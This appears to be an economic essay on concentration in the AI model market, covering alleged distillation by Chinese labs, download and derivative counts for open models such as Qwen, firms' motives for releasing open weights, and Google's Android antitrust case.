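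If each of the 16 million alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so distillation on this scale could not replace pre-training. But 16 million exchanges is twenty times the number of samples in R1's large fine-tuning stage. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for a mid-range model's output in early 2025, the set would cost about $480,000. Hiring people to write 16 million worked examples would cost far more.

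Taboga doubts that copying gets a rival very far on long tasks. A model trained to imitate another one sees only the situations that its teacher got into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it reaches a situation for which it has no example to follow, and may then make more mistakes. If the chance of departing from the teacher's path is ε at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

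1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a model trained by imitation has a 1 percent chance at each step of departing from the behaviour it learned to copy, it will do so in about 10 percent of ten-step tasks and 63 percent of hundred-step tasks. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised dealing with the consequences of its own errors, so it is more likely to recover. Closed labs also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful thing to copy.

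However, the formula gives the chance of a departure, and many departures don't lead to failure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, whose 2011 paper Taboga cites for the problem, also proposed a remedy, which is to let the student act and then query the teacher for the right actions in the situations the student reached. Anyone with thousands of accounts could try this, although the extra queries would make them easier to detect. A lab can also distil first and then apply its own reinforcement learning.

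K3's results are hard to explain by imitation alone. By Taboga's own account, K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, the kind of work where copying should fail. So either Moonshot relied mostly on its own training, or distillation followed by further training works better than the argument suggests. In *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert thought that distillation helped open models "a bit" but was getting harder. In his view, the valuable part of training an agent is now the simulated tasks it practises on, which a closed lab can keep private.

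If open rivals do depend on closed leaders, they can hold down the price of what the leaders have already released, but they can't overtake them. A leader could weaken these rivals by delaying a release or restricting access, which would leave them less to copy and could widen the gap. Anthropic has already withheld one model, Mythos, from the public, citing security. Open developers would also have nothing new to copy if competition left the leader unable to pay for its next model, as it could in the quality ladder.

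Dependence on published methods carries no such risk, because DeepSeek can't take back what it has explained. It therefore matters how much of Moonshot's success came from V3 and how much from Claude. The papers show that Moonshot drew heavily on DeepSeek's work, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much Claude contributed, if at all.

### Seven entrants and their money

The seven companies below have published open models or raised money to do so. The entry on Z.ai's chips comes from Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Two of the capability comparisons come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a model family unrelated to Kimi. The funding details for the last three companies come from 2025 announcements.

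| Company | Money | Computing | Built on | Closest approach to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | 2,048 H800 chips for V3 | Its own V2; its first model largely followed Llama's design | R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science in January 2025 |
| Moonshot | Alibaba and others; reportedly sought a listing at about $30 billion | H800 chips for K2; too few to serve everyone who wanted K3 | DeepSeek-V3, Muon, DeltaNet | K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release |
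| Z.ai | Tsinghua University spin-off; listed in Hong Kong | Short of chips in February 2026 | DeepSeek's sparse attention | GLM 5.2 was about five index points behind the best closed model in mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | 512 H800 chips for one stage of M1 | Grouped-query attention, a Google method | M3 beat three closed models at avoiding invented answers, but ranked below GLM 5.2 overall |
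| Mistral | €1.7 billion round led by ASML | 3,000 H200 chips for Mistral Large 3 | A design close to DeepSeek-V3's | Behind the best Chinese models in 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | About $2 billion | Nvidia is an investor | Sold fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama before it had a model | Inkling had the best factual accuracy of the open models compared |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion round led by Nvidia | Nvidia is its lead investor | The mixture-of-experts approach | No open model near the Chinese leaders |

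None of these companies came close to the frontier without large capital. DeepSeek is the closest to an exception because it began without venture investors, but it had the backing of a hedge fund with thousands of chips. RedMonk adds that China subsidises DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI fund. Taboga cautions against treating any particular low price or training cost as simply the result of subsidies, because the effects of good engineering and public money are hard to separate.

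Money wasn't enough either. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which had $2 billion and access to the same papers as everyone else. It released Inkling in July 2026, the same week as K3. By December the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, not one from Thinking Machines or Reflection AI. Experience and a large existing research programme may matter more than money, although two or three years is a short time to judge by.

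How close K3 came to the frontier depends on the test. It ranked third on a broad index at release, and GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes it as the first open model to beat every closed one in a blind coding comparison. It ranked tenth on an index of practical agent work. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and that users would notice the difference.

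A company can also reach the frontier on benchmarks without being able to serve everyone who wants to buy its model. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because it couldn't serve the demand. It recommends running the model on 64 or more linked chips. The open weights let other companies help meet that demand, but those companies need the chips too.

### How far entry disperses power

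Even a few new companies can still reduce concentration. Going from three equal firms to six would halve the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could build models near the frontier, each would find it much easier to raise prices or cut off a customer. DeepSeek and Moonshot have made that harder, and they did so without relying on an American lab, unless Anthropic is right that they distilled its models.

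However, the entrants aren't equal to the leaders, and they may not be fully independent of each other. Four of the seven are Chinese companies subject to the same government and the same limits on buying chips. A decision by Beijing to stop the release of weights, or by Washington to tighten export controls, could affect all four at once. They also compete for much the same customers. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell sharply after K3's release, which suggests that investors thought so too.

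The number of open developers may shrink as costs rise. Lambert estimates that competing seriously costs billions of dollars and expects open developers to consolidate, probably sooner than closed ones. K3 uses three times as many parameters per token as K2, and a company that trains at that scale has to pay for each training run. Moonshot's tighter licence for K3 suggests that the company is already looking for ways to recover some of the cost.

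Publishing methods and weights has therefore made it easier for rich newcomers to build frontier models, and has probably somewhat increased the number of companies that do. It hasn't made this possible for anyone else. A company with good engineers, plenty of training text and $6 million to rent chips could follow DeepSeek's papers and perhaps train a model as good as V3. A model that good was near the frontier in December 2024, but would be about two years behind it now.

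## Whose open models do other developers build on?

Most companies that use open weights adapt somebody else's model instead of training one from scratch. As of late 2026, they most often start from Alibaba's Qwen. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, that company might have a lot of power over their developers, even though most of them pay it nothing.

### Five years of downloads

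The fullest record comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Old models look more popular in download logs than they are, because automated software keeps fetching them. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download an old Meta model that hardly anybody uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

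They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10,000, and with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one participant has everything. The Gini coefficient includes every participant, so a site with hundreds of thousands of barely used models will score high almost regardless of how usage is split among the leaders. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is more informative about the leaders.

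Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads. The index started 2021 at about 0.3 for developers, equivalent to roughly three equal firms, and 0.6 for countries. (The paper lists these two figures in the opposite order, but a developer index of 0.6 is impossible if the top three had at most 60 percent between them.)

Then Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and hobbyists made thousands of small add-ons that gave it new artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20 percent to more than 50. Individuals with no organisation behind them gained the most:

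| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69% | 45% | 42% | 37% |
| Unaffiliated users | 17% | 34% | 40% | 39% |
| Universities | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Most of this shift happened in 2023, and the unaffiliated users' share has since levelled off. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a diffusion of market power, which seems too strong. Google's most downloaded models were tools for searching and classifying text, and a watercolour style for an image generator, for example, didn't compete with them. Image generators of this type went from under 1 percent of downloads to 20 percent within a year. Much of the fall in Google's share probably reflects the growth of a new, separate market.

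Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of the past year's downloads of new models and Qwen had 4.6 percent, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that the two may be starting a new consolidation. If so, it started from a very low level. The published shares of the ten largest accounts imply a concentration index of about 0.05, the same as if roughly twenty developers had equal shares. A US regulator would call that unconcentrated.

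The largest account, with 16.4 percent, was a community account for LM Studio, an application for running models on a personal computer. The account repackages models that other people trained, so the index by original developer is probably higher than 0.05, but calculating it requires knowing which model each file came from.

### How researchers infer a family tree

A derivative model starts from another model's weights. People who upload one to Hugging Face can add a label that gives the parent model and the method used to modify it. In a listing by the security company Endor Labs, for example, a small chat model is labeled as fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Labels are often missing, so Longpre and colleagues also paid annotators to read the documentation of 2,875 popular models, which accounted for half of all downloads.

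*Economies of Open Intelligence* credits the original developer by following the chain of parents back to a model with no recorded parent. A later version, submitted to a journal, gives all the credit for a merged model to the first parent listed, and lets the uploader keep the credit if no parent is on record.

Suppose a startup fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen on legal documents and a hobbyist compresses the result to fit on a laptop. Downloads of the laptop version count towards Alibaba if both uploaders record which model they started from, but towards the startup if only the hobbyist does. LM Studio trains no base models, yet its account still appears among the leading developers after downloads are reassigned this way, presumably because many of its files have no recorded parent model.

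The method also misses some of the ways developers build on open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took much of its design from DeepSeek but didn't use its weights, so it counts as an original model. Distillation doesn't appear in the tree either, unless the developer mentions it. Nor does a company that adapts Qwen for its own product and never uploads the result, which is probably the usual case for commercial products.

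### The lead of Qwen

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Google came second with 82,506. Developers had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), about what that pace would have produced.

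Alibaba gives a figure of more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that this is about twice Hugging Face's count, and that Alibaba also runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope. ModelScope may account for some of the difference.

An undated table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, breaks down a slightly earlier count by type. Google and Meta each have two accounts in it, which are combined here.

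| Original developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | Compressed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 78,190 | 39,063 | 35,682 | 3,226 |
| Meta | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 |

Seventy percent of the Qwen derivatives are adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model, and a student can make one in an afternoon on a single graphics chip. Among models listed as fine-tuned, Qwen ranks third, behind Google and Meta, though their totals include many years of older models.

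A derivative count gives that student's experiment the same weight as a product with a million users. Some derivatives may not reflect a person's choice at all, since by September 2026 software identifying itself as an AI agent was creating about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. But Qwen's lead doesn't come only from unused models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, a low bar that still removes abandoned experiments, and Qwen's share of those also grew throughout 2025.

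### Why the counts say little about use

Whether Qwen or DeepSeek is the leading open developer depends on the measure. Qwen has about 18 times as many derivatives as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' last year of data. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek also took first place by number of requests on the gateway OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, after Google had held it for 51 weeks. The likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so most people buy their output from a host, while Qwen comes in many sizes, including some that a hobbyist can fine-tune at home.

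Download counts are also a poor measure of use. An inference provider can download a model once and serve a billion requests with it, while a test server may download the same model every morning and serve none. Most downloads are of models far too small to compete with frontier models. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that, among models that declare a size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 percent. A company could therefore lead Hugging Face's download charts without taking any customers from Anthropic.

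Even the download totals aren't comparable. The summer report counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in about seven months of 2026, almost as many as Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years. Qwen has grown quickly, but different counting rules must explain much of the gap. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cites the same report as giving Google 418 million downloads and Meta 227 million. Qwen therefore leads Google by almost five to one in downloads but by less than two to one in derivatives. Zhang also attributes a 3 billion figure for Qwen to Hugging Face, but TNW traced it to an email from Alibaba.

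The 2025 version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* described a consolidation of "market power". The journal version refers instead to download-based usage and says it does not claim that downloads measure deployment or revenue. It also repeats the analysis with a six-month age limit and with no age limit. The fall in concentration and the rise in 2025 appeared each time, so the trend is more robust than any single share.

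### What products gain from somebody else's weights

Harvey, the legal AI company, restored its margin by building its own model on Kimi K3. But it still depends on K3's licence, on access to a large cluster of chips, and on Moonshot, K3's developer, for any successor.

Developers who build on open weights can still depend on a frontier firm. AT&T saved money by moving work from Anthropic and OpenAI to customised versions of Gemma and Nemotron, but Gemma comes from Google, another frontier firm. If Google let Gemma fall behind, AT&T would have to find another supplier. Google is also the second-largest source of models that others adapt on Hugging Face, measured by number of derivatives.

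The Singaporean team that adapted Llama to Southeast Asian languages avoided nearly all the cost of training a model of that size. But Meta kept its next flagship model closed, so the team couldn't count on a better Llama to adapt.

Other companies avoid relying on one supplier. Xu and colleagues mention the coding tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. They also say that experience with one model can discourage switching. For example, a coding assistant records which suggestions programmers accept, and its makers use those records to tune the product to a particular model's behavior.

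### Can a supplier have power over people who pay it nothing?

The best argument that Alibaba has power is that it decides which sizes of the next Qwen to release, which languages to train it on and what its licence allows. It has already restricted commercial use of its largest model, and TNW reports that it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. The Chinese government has also been considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models, which could override Alibaba's decisions.

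If a model's training data is secret, users can't easily continue the project themselves, as they might with Linux. The share of Hugging Face downloads that went to models with public training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025. Raschka writes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that many companies now share only their fine-tuned models and not the base models, so anyone who builds on them also inherits the supplier's choices about how the model should behave.

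Once most tutorials, tools and adapters are made for Qwen, a new developer has a reason to choose it even if another model is slightly better. Any security flaw or political slant in Qwen could also spread to thousands of derivatives. Being the default would give Alibaba considerable influence, though it isn't obvious how the company could make money from it.

The most Alibaba could charge a company for a new version of Qwen depends on the quality of the alternatives and the cost of learning a new model, and it would be the same whether Qwen had a thousand derivatives or 170,000. Suppose a company has a product built on the current Qwen. The next version would be worth $100,000 a year to it, less $20,000 to adapt the product. A rival open model would be worth $90,000, less $35,000 to adapt the product, because the team doesn't know the rival as well. Before paying for either model, the company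 would gain $80,000 from the new Qwen and $55,000 from the rival, so it would pay at most $25,000 for Qwen. If there were no rival, it would pay up to $80,000.

Adapters create less lock-in than one might expect from their number. An adapter made for one version of Qwen generally doesn't work with the next, so its owner has to train a new one anyway and could build it on Gemma instead. The owner can reuse the training data and tests with either model.

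The history of open models also suggests that leads are short. Llama was once the usual starting point, but by summer 2026 it had less than a quarter as many derivatives as Qwen. theCUBE Research concludes that an installed base isn't permanent. Interconnects expects Qwen's advantage to take a year or more to unwind, which is a long time in AI but very short compared with the decades Windows has dominated personal computers.

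Alibaba's position looks much weaker than that of a closed vendor with the same number of dependents. It can disappoint the companies that build on Qwen, but it can't take away the models they already have, and it can charge for the next version only as long as nobody else gives away something nearly as good. Several companies are trying to offer such a model. In autumn 2026 Meta released Muse-Glimmer-30B under the permissive Apache licence, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. By the end of November, developers had downloaded Meta's model 1.25 million times and Nvidia's 2.44 million times.

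## Why do large companies give models away?

Alibaba, Nvidia and Meta spend heavily on training models and then let other companies use them for free. The usual explanation is that each sells something else, and sells more of it when models are cheap. This explains Nvidia's releases well, but Meta's less well than people often assume.

### Cheapening a complement

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, applied this idea to free software in his essay "Strategy Letter V" (Joel on Software, 2002). He noticed that most companies spending a lot on open-source software did so because it was good for business, and concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", which means turning those complements into interchangeable goods that sell for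 little more than they cost. For example, IBM was becoming a consulting company, and Spolsky argued that it supported free business software because customers who use such software also need consultants. The idea is probably older than his essay. *Laws of Tech*, a survey of the pattern, suggests that he took it from a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

Suppose 100 buyers each want an AI system made up of one chip and one model, and the amounts they are willing to pay are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One company sells the chip, which costs 10 to make, and another sells the model, which costs nothing to copy. If the two prices add up to P, then 100 − P buyers purchase a system. When each company sets the price that maximizes its own profit given the other's price, the chip sells for 40 and the model for 30. Thirty buyers pay the combined price of 70, and each company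 makes a profit of 900.

Now the chipmaker trains an equally good model and publishes the weights. Its profit at a chip price of p is

(p − 10)(100 − p),

which peaks at p = 55. The chipmaker sells 45 chips instead of 30, charges more for each, and earns 2,025. Buyers save the 30 they used to pay for the model, but half of that saving goes to the chipmaker through the higher chip price.

| | No free model | Free model worth 20 less than the paid one | Free model as good as the paid one |
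|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Price of the paid model | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Systems sold | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Chipmaker's profit | 900 | 1,225 | 2,025 |
| Model vendor's profit | 900 | 700 | 0 |

In the middle column, the model vendor keeps every customer by cutting its price to 20. Nobody uses the free model, yet publishing it raises the chipmaker's profit by 325. A free model worth 30 less than the paid one would have no effect. Spolsky similarly argued that a graphics chipmaker would like video games to be cheap but can't easily make them so, because a hit such as *Halo* has no real substitute.

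The strategy is also profitable only if training and publishing the model costs less than 1,125 for the equally good model, or less than 325 for the worse one. The chipmaker also needs some power over the price of its chips. If a rival sold an identical chip for 10, competition would hold the price there and buyers would get the whole benefit of the free model. If two chipmakers charged the same price and split the market equally, each would get half the benefit, but only one would pay for the training.

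A company that already sells both products gains much less from giving the model away. It would charge 55 for the pair and earn 2,025, the same as if it gave the model away and charged 55 for the chip. If buyers can run the free model on another company's chips, it does better by charging for the model. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that dominates one product and earns little from models.

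### Nvidia, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI

| Company | Main sources of income | Gives away | Keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and the systems around them | Nemotron models | Chip designs |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | Most Qwen models | Some commercial rights to its largest model |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, subscriptions | Gemma models | Gemini models |
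| OpenAI | Subscriptions, paid access to models | gpt-oss models | Flagship GPT models |
| Meta | Advertising | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder |

Nvidia is closest to the chipmaker in the example. Everyone who runs a model needs chips, and Nvidia earns far more from chips than from models. In December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Nemotron 3 as an open platform for developers who build agents, which use a great deal of computing. Nvidia's licence for its open models lets people release modified versions under their own terms, as one would expect if the company wants as many people as possible to run models. Its engineers probably also learn what the next chip has to do by training models, so Nvidia might build some even if it had no interest in making models cheaper.

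Alibaba sells cloud computing, including the hosted access to Qwen that Xu and colleagues describe. But customers can take Qwen's weights to Amazon or Fireworks, so Alibaba gets only some of the hosting business even though it pays for all of the training. This may be why it restricts commercial use of its largest model and wants heavy users to pay.

Google and OpenAI sell access to models, so a free model could take customers from their paid ones. Both have limited this risk by publishing models much less capable than their best. Google said the Gemma models it launched in February 2024 were built from the same research as Gemini, but they were small enough to run on a laptop, where Google had little to sell. Gemma also gets developers used to Google's tools.

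OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under a permissive licence and kept its flagship models closed. Its announcement recommended the paid service to developers who wanted to process images or use built-in tools, so gpt-oss worked partly as a free sample. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he wanted the world to build on an American open model based on democratic values. Timing probably mattered too. DeepSeek had published R1, a free reasoning model, seven months earlier, and a company loses very little by giving away a model of similar quality to one that is already free.

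### Meta when it had no models to sell

Meta began publishing Llama in February 2023. Mark Zuckerberg explained why in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research, whereas a similar release would do so for companies that sell access to models (Fortune, 2025). He also complained about the limits Apple puts on Meta's apps and said he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. And he expected outsiders to improve Llama. He wrote that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them.

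Llama was more like an input to Meta's own products than a complement to its advertising, though people often describe it as the latter. Llama is tied less closely to advertising than to chips, because running it requires a chip but doesn't require looking at Instagram. Meta needed a good model for its products, and it gained if other people made that model cheaper to run. Publishing Llama also made it less likely that OpenAI or Google would become the only supplier.

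Even a small effect on advertising would be worth a lot to Meta. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Meta's advertising revenue had reached $59.36 billion a quarter by August 2026. If cheap models led to enough new content and new small businesses to raise that revenue by 1 percent, Meta would take in almost $600 million more each quarter. Nobody seems to have measured whether cheap models have had such an effect.

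Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) thought that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. Qiu and colleagues' theory similarly predicts that a developer opens a weak model and keeps a strong one closed.

### Three changes of policy in 2026

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. The company had reorganised its AI work after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. According to Jewish World Review's *Zuckerberg AI*, Meta now gave priority to proprietary models it could charge for. It offers Muse Spark to outside developers through its own service.

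On 10 August Meta partly reversed this. It published the small model Muse Glimmer, trained on Muse Spark's outputs, and Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

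When Meta published the weights of a larger model, it already had two better models, both closed. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder on 12 October. Three days later, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks this is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, then said Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities".

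A sincere belief in openness doesn't explain this sequence very well. Zuckerberg's August essay argues that the most dangerous situation would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Meta does let people use Muse Wonder, but it controls who can use the model and on what terms, which is the kind of central control the essay warns about.

The advertising explanation has a different problem. Meta's advertising business was much the same in April 2026 as in 2024, so if free models helped it in 2024, they presumably still did in April. By then, however, Meta had models to sell and an enormous bill to pay. In an October interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models. In the terms of the worked example, Meta had become a company that sells both products, so giving away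 its best model would now reduce its sales.

The licence for Muse Spark Open supports this reading. By Lambert's account, any company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta, whereas a company that only wanted cheap models would let anyone host them and compete the price down. Lambert notes that other open developers use such terms to get a share of what hosts earn. The licence also requires products to display the words "Built with Muse" and extends its conditions to the model's outputs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that "limited commercial terms" allow many developers to use the model for free.

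The best explanation is probably that Meta sells its newest models and gives away those it can no longer charge much for. Lambert places Muse Spark Open above GLM 5.2 but behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Muse Wonder, by contrast, was behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks. Meta could still hope to sell access to something like Muse Spark in April, before K3 and GLM 5.2 came out, but by October it would have been competing with free models that were just as good.

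Meta also had something to gain from the release. Lambert finds that developers use Western open models far more than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, so there was a gap in the market for a strong American model. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* similarly attributes the August reversal to the surging cost of running AI and to businesses wanting control of their models.

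Wang's safety argument might still be true. A company's strongest model is usually both the riskiest to publish and the most valuable to sell, so when the company keeps that model closed, outsiders can't tell whether safety or revenue was the deciding reason.

### Recruiting, regulators and foreign customers

Researchers like to publish their work, so openness might help a company hire them. Meta's experience suggests that money can attract them instead. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, the company Wang co-founded. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then hired researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That team built a closed model. Perhaps Meta could have paid less if it had promised to publish the results.

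Shared engineering benefits Meta, but probably only modestly. Muse Spark Open runs on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia and works with most of the popular programs for running models. If outsiders make those programs faster, Meta can use the improvements too. Developers who build their tools around one Muse model may also find the next one easier to adopt. But Meta would get much of this from publishing only its software and a small model such as Glimmer.

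Constantin suggests a regulatory motive. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". This exemption gives a company a reason to open its weaker models but not its best. The motive fits Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence. It fits Muse Spark Open less well, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models from the exemption if their licences restrict use by large companies or require them to buy separate permission.

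Meta's interest in American policy is clearer. In his essay, Zuckerberg asks the US government to loosen its restrictions on training data and protect distillation, arguing that American open models will otherwise lose to foreign ones. Nolan points out that openness gives Meta a political argument for government support. Meta also wants permits for data centres, so it has good reason to present its products as a national asset.

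Openness may matter most to customers who don't trust the supplier's government. A German manufacturer, for example, might worry that Beijing or Washington could cut off its access to a closed model. Alibaba's chairman said in Turin in October that open source was Europe's only route to independence. A week later, Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) calls this "strategic market openness". Foster remains critical of the leading firms' power but thinks their contest for global leadership may benefit other companies.

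### Does self-interest matter?

The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model and almost never agrees with Zuckerberg. It called his August essay self-serving and full of ridiculous claims, but agreed with him about open source. This position is reasonable, because a startup that runs Muse Spark Open saves the same amount whatever Meta's reasons were.

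Self-interest can make a company's releases more dependable. Nvidia will probably keep publishing models for as long as they help it sell chips, whereas a company that publishes out of generosity might stop when money is short. But this motive lasts only as long as the business that supports it. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could be open because it didn't sell access to models, and less than two years later it was selling that access.

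For concentration, what a company is trying to weaken probably matters more than whether it is selfish. In the worked example, the chipmaker's free model destroys another company's monopoly, and buyers benefit as the price of a system falls from 70 to 55. But the chipmaker's share of the industry's profit rises from half to all of it, which raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, measured by profit, from 5,000 to 10,000.

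Now suppose the model vendor had been planning to spend its 900 on designing its own chip. The free model takes away that money, so the company most likely to challenge the chipmaker can no longer do so. Buyers still pay 55 today, but they lose the lower chip price that a second chipmaker would have brought. The same release can therefore weaken a rival's monopoly while protecting the releasing company's own. In a well-known case, people have suspected Google of releasing the Android code to protect its own monopoly.

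Meta seems to have released its models mainly to weaken competitors. It earned almost nothing from models when it published Llama, so a free model could reduce competitors' revenue without hurting its own. Meta may also have been protecting its advertising business, since people who spend time on ChatGPT instead of Instagram see fewer of its advertisements. Nvidia has more to protect, because several of the largest buyers of its chips also develop models, and Google already designs its own chips. If open models reduce what these companies earn from AI, they will have less money to spend on replacing Nvidia's chips. However, Google and Amazon could pay for chip design with profits from their other businesses, so Nvidia can't count on free models to stop them.

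## Did open code weaken Google's control of Android and Chromium?

Google publishes the code of Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, and of Chromium, the browser Chrome is built on. Anyone may copy either one, change it and sell the result without paying Google. But Google has kept most of its control over both, mainly by holding on to things outside the code that phone makers and users didn't want to give up.

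### The free part of Android

Google bought Android's original developer in 2005 because it expected people to move from desktop computers to phones and wanted them to keep using Google Search. When Google finishes a new version of Android, it publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use it to build a separate operating system, called a fork.

The published code covers only the basic functions of a phone. Much of what buyers think of as Android is a closed bundle called Google Mobile Services. *Appendix E* of a 2022 study by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists Gmail, Maps, YouTube, the Play Store and Google Play Services among the bundle's contents. Play Services runs in the background and provides other companies' apps with functions such as location and notifications. An app that relies on these functions won't work properly on a phone without Play Services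 unless its developer pays to rework it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), Google didn't dispute that the gap between its closed interfaces and the open code widened throughout the years at issue, 2011 to 2018.

A phone maker could use Android for free, but it needed Google's permission to sell a phone with the apps its customers expected.

### What Google asked for in return

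The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) reports that manufacturers told the Commission the Play Store was a "must-have". To get it, they had to sign what Google called anti-fragmentation agreements, promising not to sell even one device running a fork (a modified version of Android) that Google hadn't approved. For example, a company that sold 50 million phones a year and wanted to try a fork on 1 million of them would have risked losing the Play Store on the other 49 million.

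Manufacturers also had to pre-install Google Search and, from 2012, Chrome. They could add a rival search app, but people tend to use whatever is already on the phone. In 2016, more than 95 percent of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25 percent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. Any preference for Microsoft's products among people who bought Windows phones would hardly explain a gap this large.

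Finally, Google shared its advertising revenue with manufacturers and mobile networks that kept rival search services off a whole range of devices. Suppose Google pays a manufacturer $5 for each of 10 million phones on this condition, and a rival wants its app on 1 million of them. The manufacturer would lose $50 million from Google, so the rival would have to pay $50 per phone to make up the loss. Google later switched to agreements that covered each device separately. Under those agreements, the rival in the example would need to pay only slightly more than $5 per phone.

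These conditions worked together. From 2011 to 2016, revenue-sharing agreements of either type covered more than half of the Android devices sold in Europe with Google's apps, so the freedom to add a rival search app to those devices was mostly theoretical.

### The European rulings

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android practices and gave it 90 days to end them. Google replied that Android had created more choice, according to SCL's *Google Fine for Android Dominance Actions*.

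The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in September 2022 but cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The court's press release, *The General Court largely confirms the Commission’s decision* (2022), says the court annulled the finding against the range-wide revenue-sharing agreements. The Commission hadn't shown that the agreements covered a significant part of the market, and it had made errors in testing whether an equally efficient rival could have competed. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal in *Google Android* (2026) and confirmed the reduced fine.

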